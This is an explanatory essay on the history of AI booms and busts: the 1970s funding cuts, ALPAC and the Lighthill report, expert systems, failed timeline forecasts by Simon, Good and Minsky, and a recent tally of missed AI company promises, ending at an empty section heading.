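# AI's own history of boom and bust as a guide to current expectations

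## What is the argument from AI's past busts?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Its founders first met as a group at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Since then interest in AI, and money for it, have risen and fallen more than once, and many people draw a lesson from that record for the claims that companies and researchers make now. Their reasoning has four steps:

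1. AI has boomed before.
2. Those booms ended in disappointment.
3. Today's boom resembles them.
4. Today's claims therefore deserve a discount.

The argument is that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, encountered it in nearly this form. Sceptics also used it against the boom of the 1980s. In 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed a book that warned Americans about Japan's new AI programme, and remarked that leading American researchers had described the same ambitions as nearly realised a quarter of a century before. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts how that boom was faltering too by the end of the decade.

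Garvey holds that a bust has followed every AI boom. He also offers a reason, which matters because a pattern with so few repetitions could be coincidence. In the 1960s, researchers won grants from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), by promising much more than they delivered. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled years later that they felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more, until officials at the agency lost patience and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. If he is right, the disappointment came from how researchers competed for money, and a better technique alone would not have prevented it.

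### Three techniques and four periods

Each AI boom had its own method. In rule-based AI, people write knowledge down as logical rules. Expert systems, the kind of rule-based AI that companies bought in the 1980s, use if-then rules. Engineers develop these rules by interviewing a human specialist, then correct them where test cases go wrong. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' orders into specifications for its computers, began with 480 such rules.

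In machine learning, the rules come from examples instead of a programmer. For instance, an engineer gives a program thousands of photographs, some labeled "cat" and some not, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it can recognize cats in new pictures. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers of simple calculating units, loosely modeled on the brain.

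A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, mostly using writing from the internet. A network that predicts text well can also answer questions, translate and summarise, and one such model powered ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes language models as one more way to capture human knowledge. Engineers now get that knowledge from unchecked text instead of through interviews, as they did in the 1980s.

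Senator's history and that of Kahn (2025), in *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?*, together give roughly these periods:

| Period | Leading technique | Main funder | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1973 | Hand-written rules and logic, with early neural networks as a rival | The US military, above all ARPA | Official reviewers condemned the results in 1966 and 1973; the US and British governments cut grants |
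| The 1980s | Expert systems | Large companies, and the governments of the US, Japan, Britain and others | The market for Lisp machines collapsed from 1987; DARPA cut back; companies gave up their expert systems |
| The 2010s | Deep learning | Technology companies and carmakers | Firms missed their dates for driverless cars; the wider boom went on |
| Since 2022 | Language models | Venture capital and the largest technology companies | Still running |

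Lisp machines were computers built to run programs in Lisp, the main language of AI research at the time. Kahn treats deep learning and language models as one uninterrupted boom, so the line at 2022 marks a change in technique and promises more than the end of a boom.

Accounts differ on who funded the AI boom of the 1980s. Garvey calls ARPA the primary funder of AI research in both early booms. Kahn reports that American corporations were spending more than a billion dollars on expert systems by 1985, while DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, eventually gave universities more than a hundred million. Both can be right, because Garvey is writing about research and Kahn mostly about purchases. The source of the money matters because governments cut their grants after reviewers judged the research poor, whereas companies dropped expert systems because they cost too much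 to maintain and failed on unusual cases. Kahn finds that the present boom is almost entirely privately funded, so the 1980s look like a closer precedent than the first boom.

### Boom, bust and "AI winter"

A boom is a period when spending on a technology and the claims made for it both rise quickly. A bust is a steep fall in that spending, or in the value of the technology's companies, after a boom. An AI winter is a bust in both funding and interest that affects AI as a whole and lasts several years. Writers who use "AI winter" more loosely count more of them. Kahn says the next would be at least the fourth, and Senator lists two. The historian Thomas Haigh counts only one, and in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he disputes the one that others place in the 1970s.

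The phrase "AI winter" came from AI researchers themselves, near the top of the 1980s boom. Kahn credits Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky of MIT with coining it in 1984, at a panel during the annual meeting of AAAI, the American association for AI. The panel's transcript, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), does not support this account. Minsky was not on the panel, and the moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, introduced "AI Winter" as a name that some people already used. He also mentioned a joke about nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Minsky and Schank did express doubts in Fortune magazine in 1984, which may be why their names stuck to the phrase. They argued that expert systems mostly relied on twenty-year-old programming methods that cheaper computers had made practical.

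McDermott sketched a worst case for five years ahead, though he thought it unlikely. DARPA's self-driving vehicles would fail to roll, Japan's government would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, the large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to get funding.

Schank was gloomier and described how a bust could happen. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", although in the usual retelling pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. He said big companies such as Exxon and Xerox were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. The groups would produce less than the companies expected, and the companies' presidents would complain to officials as high as the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions and got nothing. Research would then suffer,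 because big business had a large say in what was "in" and "out" in government. Schank added that the AI might be sound and merely need more years than anyone had planned for.

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was taking place just as McDermott had described it. He is right about DARPA, which abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. But the claim that "every start-up" failed goes too far. Senator follows the four best-known expert-system firms, and all of them outlived the 1980s, although the market they had hoped for collapsed. Buyers took over two of them in the late 1990s, and the other two lasted into the present century.

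### Base rates and the choice of comparison

Suppose a builder promises to refit a bathroom in three weeks. The customer can check the plan step by step: two days to strip the room, four for the pipes, a week for the tiles. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case at hand. Or the customer can ignore the details and look at how the builder's earlier jobs went, which gives the outside view. If eight of his last ten bathrooms ran late, those ten are the reference class, the set of comparable past cases, and eight in ten is the base rate, how often lateness occurred in that set. The outside view allows for problems that nobody thought to list, but it depends on the choice of reference class. The customer has to decide whether to include kitchens, or bathrooms by other builders.

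The argument from past busts takes the outside view, predicting AI's future from the record of similar fields. People at the 1984 panel already disagreed about which fields were similar. A mathematician in the audience compared AI to aerospace and to mathematics, where a shortage of PhDs in the early 1960s had become a glut by the end of the decade. He expected AI to go bust but survive. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University preferred a comparison with biotechnology, where people had made incredible claims but many companies had then returned to solid research without going bust. He rejected the comparison with machine translation, which had lost its American funding in 1966, because that field had rested on too few ideas. He expected an "AI dusk" at most. The mathematician's prediction was closer, but one case isn't enough to establish which comparison is right in general.

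Whether today's boom belongs with the earlier ones depends on what counts as a similarity. Senator finds that the expert-systems boom and the present one both called for special hardware, and that in both the favoured technique became prominent at the field's main conference, although the scale differs. He counts eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles at the first AAAI conference, in 1980, and 264 naming large language models in 2025. But small firms built Lisp machines, the special hardware of the expert-systems boom, in small numbers and mainly for research laboratories, while some of the world's richest corporations now supply the chips. Senator also allows that a boom can end in disillusionment, in a slow deflation to a realistic level, or in what he calls explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations. He puts the internet in the last group, despite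 the hype of the late 1990s. Including the internet in the reference class gives a lower base rate of disappointment than counting only AI.

### Late, unfunded or stuck

The argument from AI's past busts can concern promises not met on time, funding that is withdrawn, or technical progress that slows. People who use the argument often slide from one of these to another, though one kind of failure may be weak evidence of another. If a builder finishes eight bathrooms out of ten late, we can infer little about whether the taps will leak.

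Speakers at the 1984 panel disagreed about whether broken promises would lead to lost money. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who designed XCON, described four kinds of mistaken expectations: what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed and how often a finished system would err. In each case, he expected disappointed customers to learn from the mistake and carry on. Events in the 1980s contradicted him. According to Haigh, the market for expert-system software failed because most companies could not build up the skills to use it, which was one of the four disappointments McDermott had thought harmless.

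The 2010s fit his view better. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors aimed for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* warned in 2018 that such predictions looked increasingly misguided and could bring on a new winter. The carmakers missed their dates, but no AI winter followed.

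A missed prediction date is also weak evidence that something is impossible. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

Progress and spending can also move in opposite directions. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train neural networks of several layers by backpropagation, which corrects the inner layers a little after each attempt, and researchers soon had networks that could read handwriting on envelopes and cheques. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Schank feared the opposite, that progress would slow while money was plentiful. He told the panel that start-ups and big companies were drawing people away from the hard scientific problems,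 and that ARPA had more research money than there were researchers to spend it on.

In each of the three periods that have ended, people broke a prominent promise: a computer chess champion, DARPA's self-driving vehicle, and the driverless car. Funders withdrew from AI as a whole in two of the three on the usual account, and in only one on Haigh's. Three cases are very few for estimating odds, but assuming that funding collapses as often as promises are broken would still overstate the risk. There is no comparable count for slower progress, because that would require a measure of what the machines could do. Haigh charts how often books mention AI, which fell by 2010 to less than a third of its peak, but that measures how much people wrote about AI rather than its abilities.

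Past booms also differed in what they promised. Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that enthusiasm in the 1980s was mainly for narrow, commercial expert systems. A collection of old forecasts he examined contains only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals from 1971 to 1992, though he warns that its compilers may have missed others. The present boom includes both kinds of promise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build human-level AI, while businesses are buying language models in the hope of higher productivity, as they once bought expert systems. Doubts about Altman's claim have one close precedent, in the 1950s and 1960s, and doubts that businesses will get their money's worth have one in the 1980s.

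## How far off were the dates that AI researchers and companies promised?

The chess prediction, which missed its date by thirty years, was one of four that Herbert Simon made in a speech on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh. He was speaking at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to problems of management. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. This last prediction makes more sense in light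 of a remark quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon, where he insists that a program that simulates human thought is itself a theory, just as a set of equations is a theory in physics.

Simon based his ten-year predictions on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but guarantee nothing. Computers already solved well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and work out by a known procedure. Simon thought heuristics now let programs also handle ill-structured problems, which include most of an executive's important decisions. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, means finding the right words, and no procedure does that. His evidence was thin. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post, quotes his warning that working examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from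 the letter A, one found proofs of theorems, one played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed in the style of Palestrina.

Computers reached the goals in chess, mathematics and music about forty years after the speech, though it is debatable whether the mathematics was "important" or the music had "considerable" aesthetic value. Most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs.

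The mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good went further than Simon and forecast what people now call an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Muehlhauser traced Good's forecasts to their original texts, and the dates kept moving:

- In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so between about 1972 and 1989.
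- In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling all the hardest problems of science by 1978, at a cost somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion. The main difficulty, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a baby's would then need only more money.
- In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years.

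Between 1962 and 1970, then, eight years went by and Good's date moved back by sixteen.

Marvin Minsky wrote in a 1967 textbook that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He gave no year, so the table uses 28 years for a generation, which is a guess at what he meant. In 1961 he had been more careful, saying only that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime.

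| Forecast | Time allowed | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 10 years | Happened after 40 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work that a person can | 20 years | Has not happened after 66 years |
| Good, 1962: machines take over the hardest problems of science | 16 years | Has not happened after 64 years |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is substantially solved | About 28 years | Missed its date; people dispute whether it is true now |

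### What Simon meant in 1960

Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is probably the most quoted in the field. Critics usually quote the sentence alone, as Melanie Mitchell did in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In the original, that sentence begins with "Technologically", but in the next, which begins with "Economically", Simon predicted that people would keep their jobs wherever they had the greatest comparative advantage.

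Comparative advantage is the principle that workers should do what they are *relatively* best at, even if someone else is better at everything. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the example of a person who is better than a colleague at both managing and secretarial work. It may still be better for the colleague to do all the secretarial work if the first person's lead in managing is larger. Simon expected people in 1980 to still be doing work on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and providing face-to-face services.

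Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI, which seems too generous. Because of comparative advantage, people can keep their jobs even if machines beat them at every task, so Simon could expect people to stay employed and still mean exactly what he wrote about the machines. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes other lines of Simon's from 1960 that are harder to excuse. Simon expected that the technical means to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in "much less than 25 years", and a copy of the brain's problem-solving powers within a decade.

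The full passage also shows that Simon did not predict mass unemployment. He expected more mahouts (elephant drivers) and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer scientists and executives. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and expected the average income to be $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. That is growth of about 3.5% a year, which is slower than one would expect if machines could do anything. Simon was wrong by decades about what machines could do, but Langlois finds that his predictions about how people and machines would divide up work by 1985 hold up remarkably well.

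### The Life magazine quotation

Perhaps the most extravagant forecast of the period was attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In November 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a Stanford robot. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and that a few months later it would be a genius.

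Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was switching computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

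It is less clear what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest such remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find was from 1977, and the earliest by Minsky was from 1981. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. The list of missed forecasts should include "within a generation", which Minsky published under his own name, but not "three to eight years".

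### How many people believed the forecasts

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype from 1956 to 1973 was real, but that later writers often exaggerate it. The collection of published forecasts he examined contains only five by the earliest AI scientists. Most early papers gave no date at all, and sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to give one. Some writers hedged heavily. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be capable of much military thinking around 1980. On that basis he expected people and computers to work as partners for about fifteen years before that, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

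Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, can seem optimistic or cautious about AI depending on which of his statements are quoted. Mitchell quotes him as confidently expecting in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would leave the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. The same year, he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had had only qualified success, and that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines clever enough to take over were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser, who relies on the panel and the later article, counts Shannon among the sober forecasters.

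The nearest thing to a fair sample is a survey from 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| In 20 years or less | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The middle respondent therefore expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, and more than two in five expected it later. Simon's twenty years would have put him in the most optimistic group. But the respondents had seen twelve more years of slow progress than Simon had in 1960, and the American government had already cut its funding for machine translation, so the survey can't show what the field believed when optimism was at its height. Apparently, nobody asked the respondents how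 sure they were.

### Whether Dreyfus would have persuaded a fair reader

Missed dates are a useful guide only if people could have known better at the time, and Muehlhauser asked whether he would have. The best candidate for a warning was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 for RAND, a research institute close to the US Air Force. Muehlhauser expected little from the report because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he judged it largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

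He thinks it would probably have persuaded him then too. Dreyfus wrote plainly enough for readers with no training in philosophy. AI researchers rarely answered him, and when they did, they often misdescribed his claims in ways anyone could catch by reading the report.

Muehlhauser also gives reasons for doubt. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could never do something when he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs of his day. Experts in the field dismissed him, and readers in the 1960s had more reason than readers today to trust experts' forecasts, because the studies showing how badly experts predict came decades later. Readers also had to tell good critics from bad ones. The librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 book attacked AI with an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, and Muehlhauser gave up on it after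 four chapters. Muehlhauser also can't set aside his knowledge of how the next fifty years went.

His answer depends on how long he would have studied the question. With fewer than 15 hours, mostly spent talking with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40, he would probably have ended up a sceptic. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, was an outsider who became a sceptic without Dreyfus's help. He told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers, and McCarthy then tried and failed to win him over. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

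Still, Dreyfus based his case on the flaws of hand-written symbolic programs. A reader he convinced in 1965 had good reason to doubt Simon's dates, but much weaker reason to doubt a neural network fifty years later.

### A count of 239 promises

The evidence so far comes from a few famous men. A much larger count came out in December 2026, in *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently"), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. The compilers, who work for a publication called 动察Beating, collected 239 public promises and predictions that named a target year. Researchers, entrepreneurs and governments made them, the earliest in 1958.

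| Outcome | Promises | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% |
| Kept in part | 17 | 14% |
| Not kept so far | 89 | 72% |

These add up to 124 of the 239 promises. The compilers put the on-time rate at about 10%, which matches 13 out of 124. Since 13 out of 239 would be about 5%, they evidently left out the other 115 promises, many of which may not have come due yet.

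The five promises that were met late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as predicted. For the 89 still unmet, the median time since the promise is already 3.7 times the time allowed. The compilers' rule of thumb, based on these figures, is to expect a wait of ten years or more when someone in AI promises something in three.

One weakness of the count is that Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving, robotaxis and Tesla's Optimus robot. He kept five of them on time. The rate for everybody else depends on how many of his 78 are among the 124, which is unknown. If all of them are, everybody else kept 8 of 46 promises on time, or 17%. If only the five he kept are, everybody else kept 8 of 119, or 7%. Most promises missed their dates in either case, but the exact rate is uncertain.

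Driverless cars account for 95 promises, many of them Musk's, and six came true. The same calculation for all other promises gives an on-time rate of between about 6% and about 40%. Repeated promises also distort the count. In 2015 Musk promised a fully autonomous car for 2018, and in 2019 he promised a million self-driving cars within a year. A database that lists both counts two broken promises, though only one technology was late.

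The delays are also incomplete, because a promise still open after eleven years will take at least that long and may never be met. The figure of 3.7 is therefore not a typical final delay. It also depends on how far ahead people promised. A one-year promise from 2019 has now taken seven times as long as promised, while a ten-year promise from the same day is not yet due. Survival analysis handles unfinished waits by using the fact that each has already lasted a known time. The compilers used it to estimate how fast start-ups reach a value of a billion dollars, but they report a plain median for the promises.

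The classification also seems inconsistent. The compilers' first example is Simon and Newell's chess prediction, which they say took 39 years to come true instead of ten. That is 3.9 times the promised wait, yet they report that no late promise took more than 3.7 times as long as promised. Either they filed the chess prediction under another heading, perhaps as a promise kept in part, or they made a mistake. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and a collection of public promises probably contains too many notorious failures, because people keep quoting those.

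### Why the dates were too early

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames four fallacies that can make general intelligence look closer than it is. She takes the first from Dreyfus, who called it the first-step fallacy: people see a machine do one impressive thing and assume the field has moved that much closer to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. The early forecasters reasoned this way about chess. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the field's young scientists believed chess held the core of human intellect, even though many brilliant chess players are ordinary at everything else.

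The second fallacy is that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Simon once said that everything interesting in thought takes longer than a tenth of a second, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". Recognising a face turned out to be far harder to program than algebra. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving evolved over a billion years, so people do both without noticing the work involved. Someone who plans a driverless car by listing the steps of driving will leave out most of what a driver's eyes do, because drivers are not aware of doing it.

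Mitchell's third fallacy is being misled by the names researchers give their programs and tests. In 1976, eight years before he moderated the panel on the AI winter, Drew McDermott complained that researchers labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the label. He suggested calling the part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Tests have the same problem. When programs beat people on a set of questions that its makers had named a reading comprehension test, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although a program could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

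The fourth fallacy is that intelligence sits entirely in the brain, so that a computer as powerful as a brain needs only the right software to match it. Forecasters have used this idea to set dates. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in Muehlhauser's collection all extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Mitchell objects that human thought depends on the body and the emotions. Her case is weaker here, because evidence that people use their bodies to think doesn't show that a machine needs a body. In 2021 she listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than people expected, and ChatGPT, which has no body, came out the following year.

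Mitchell's list explains why a forecaster might predict too early a date, but not how far off the date would be, or why some forecasts proved too cautious. Haigh also points out that equally optimistic forecasts from the same years about computer graphics and databases were eventually met and surpassed.

The Huxiu compilation gives the less innocent explanation that an optimistic timetable is a way of raising money. It argues that such a timetable brings investors in before the technology is ready, and that much research would get no funding without it. Moravec describes the same pressure on academics in the 1960s, when he says each ARPA proposal had to promise at least as much as the last. If this explanation is right, better forecasting would not solve the problem, since a founder who knew the true date might still announce an earlier one.

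### What discount a stated date earns

The record supports a starting estimate of about one in ten that a public promise by a company or its founder will come true on time. Given the gaps in the data, anything from one in twenty to one in five would be defensible. There is less evidence for the rule that three years means ten. The chess prediction fits the rule, since it took four times as long as predicted, but nobody yet knows how long the 89 open promises will take or how many will never come true.

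The estimate for a particular promise should take into account whether the speaker needs money from the audience and whether the speaker has already moved the date, as Good did with his thinking machine and Musk with his cars.

The discount applies fully to the date but only partly to the thing promised, as the chess prediction showed. Only 18 of the 124 promises have come true in full so far, but others still could.

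The right discount is harder to quantify for forecasts of human-level AI. Simon's, Good's and Minsky's dates all passed without it, but the three men worked in the same years and knew each other's field. The 1972 survey is broader, and at least 27% of its respondents predicted human-level AI too early. Mitchell cites newer surveys, from 2016 and 2018, in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060, so nobody can check those forecasts yet.

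## Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

On the usual account, funders withdrew their money because AI researchers had not kept their promises of the 1960s, and the field went through its first winter from about 1974 to 1980. People who hold this view cite five events between 1966 and 1976, but those events had different causes and hurt different researchers.

### Machine translation loses its sponsors

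For about a decade, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for research on translating foreign documents by computer. In April 1964, at the request of the foundation's director, the president of the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to look into the field. John Pierce, the sceptic from Bell Labs, chaired it.

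The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as going from a foreign text to a useful English one without a human translator or editor. The committee wrote that nobody had yet done this for general scientific text and that it saw no immediate prospect of it. *Computers Unable To Write, U.S. Decides* (1966), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, summarized the committee's advice to scientists and spies as "learn Russian". It reported that a person could correct the computer's output, but that this took as long as translating the original by hand.

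The sponsors mostly stopped paying. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, could name only a few remaining American projects, including those at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic also lists Wayne State University on its blog, and thinks people exaggerate the committee's effect.

The committee's first recommendation was that the government fund computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers. But Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded work on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale translation, so the change of direction hurt most people in the field. It hardly affected the rest of AI, and histories usually describe the mid-1960s as AI's golden age.

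### The book on perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, the most important of the early neural networks, in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. A unit in a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot perform certain simple tasks.

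The smallest example has two inputs, and the unit should switch on when exactly one of them is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the unit must stay off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Either input alone must switch the unit on, so each weight must be larger than the threshold. But then the two weights together are also larger than the threshold, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. Training can't find suitable weights because none exist. A second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train one until backpropagation in 1986.

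The book is weak evidence for a winter in AI as a whole, because the winners of the argument were also AI researchers. Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell all preferred programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and they had most of the prestige and much of the money. According to slides by Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the leading textbooks had dropped all mention of neural networks by the early 1980s. He notes that eight people wrote the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Some work on neural networks continued as brain science, where people judged it by how well it fitted the biology.

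### ARPA starts asking for military uses

In the 1960s ARPA funded AI without formal competition or asking for specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He sent MIT a great deal of money, then returned there to run the project he had funded. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford.

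This arrangement ended for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research, and they barred ARPA from funding work without a direct link to military needs. Haigh dates the law to 1973, but the best-known rule of this kind, Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment, dates from 1969. Congress loosened it the following year. The pressure therefore began before the critical report on AI in Britain. ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA, and responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the National Science Foundation. Researchers could still get DARPA funding, but they had to justify their work in military terms and accept more conditions.

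The loss of the speech-understanding programme was stranger. ARPA began it in 1971 and gave contractors five years to build a system that could understand connected speech with a thousand-word vocabulary and few errors. Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, met the target in 1976, but ARPA declined to fund the next stage that researchers had hoped for. Officials had reason to doubt that anyone in the armed forces would use Harpy, because it could handle only sentences that followed a narrow grammar and took far longer to process a sentence than a person took to say it. Still, these researchers had met their target, so the case fits badly with Moravec's story that ARPA was punishing researchers for broken promises.

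### Lighthill's three categories

The Science Research Council provided most of Britain's public money for university science. By the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Sir James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, who was famous for his work on fluids and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that his expenses covered 39 days at £12.60 a day.

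The council published the result as Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its purpose:

- **A, Advanced Automation.** These machines replace people at a particular task, such as reading printed characters or packing containers.
- **C, Computer-based studies of the central nervous system.** Here researchers build computer models of how brains work and compare them with experiments.
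- **B, Building Robots.** These programs imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. The category covers far more than robots with arms, and includes programs that play chess or solve puzzles.

B also stood for "bridge", because its defenders said it fed ideas to the other two. Lighthill thought A belonged with engineering and C with psychology and biology. If B did not connect them, he saw no reason to treat AI as one field.

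Lighthill found some respectable work in categories A and C, though less than people had hoped. In category A he compared AI with ordinary engineering, which had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that satisfied regulators that its failure rate was below one in ten million. He found that AI programs succeeded only when programmers gave them detailed knowledge of a subject, as with DENDRAL, which infers a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. He called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted".

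Lighthill was hardest on category B. After 25 years, the best chess programs played only as well as members of an English county club. Yet in 1972 respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He made one exception, for a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It had persuaded some researchers that AI had a future after all, and Lighthill admired it too. But a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the method to break down in a larger world.

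### Why the number of possibilities matters

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities grows too fast for a computer to search. Suppose a program plans how to rearrange some blocks and can choose between ten moves at every step. There are ten one-step plans, a hundred two-step plans and a thousand three-step plans. With *n* choices at each step, there are *n* to the power *r* plans of *r* steps. The table shows how long a computer would need to check all the plans at a million a second, and how much less time it would need if it considered only three moves at each step.

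| Steps | Ten moves per step | Time needed | Three moves per step | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 plans | 0.1 seconds | 243 plans | Almost none |
| 10 | 10 billion plans | About 3 hours | 59,049 plans | 0.06 seconds |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion plans | About 32 years | 14 million plans | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 100 billion billion plans | About 3 million years | 3.5 billion plans | About an hour |

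If a program has ten moves to choose from at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancels out the advantage of more computing power.

A heuristic shortens the search, for example by rejecting seven moves out of ten as unpromising. It can cut the time from years to seconds, but it may reject the move that the solution needs, and it only delays the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill accepted that only heuristics had worked, but he objected that they came from the programmer, so that when a chess program played well, most of the intelligence was human.

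### What his critics replied

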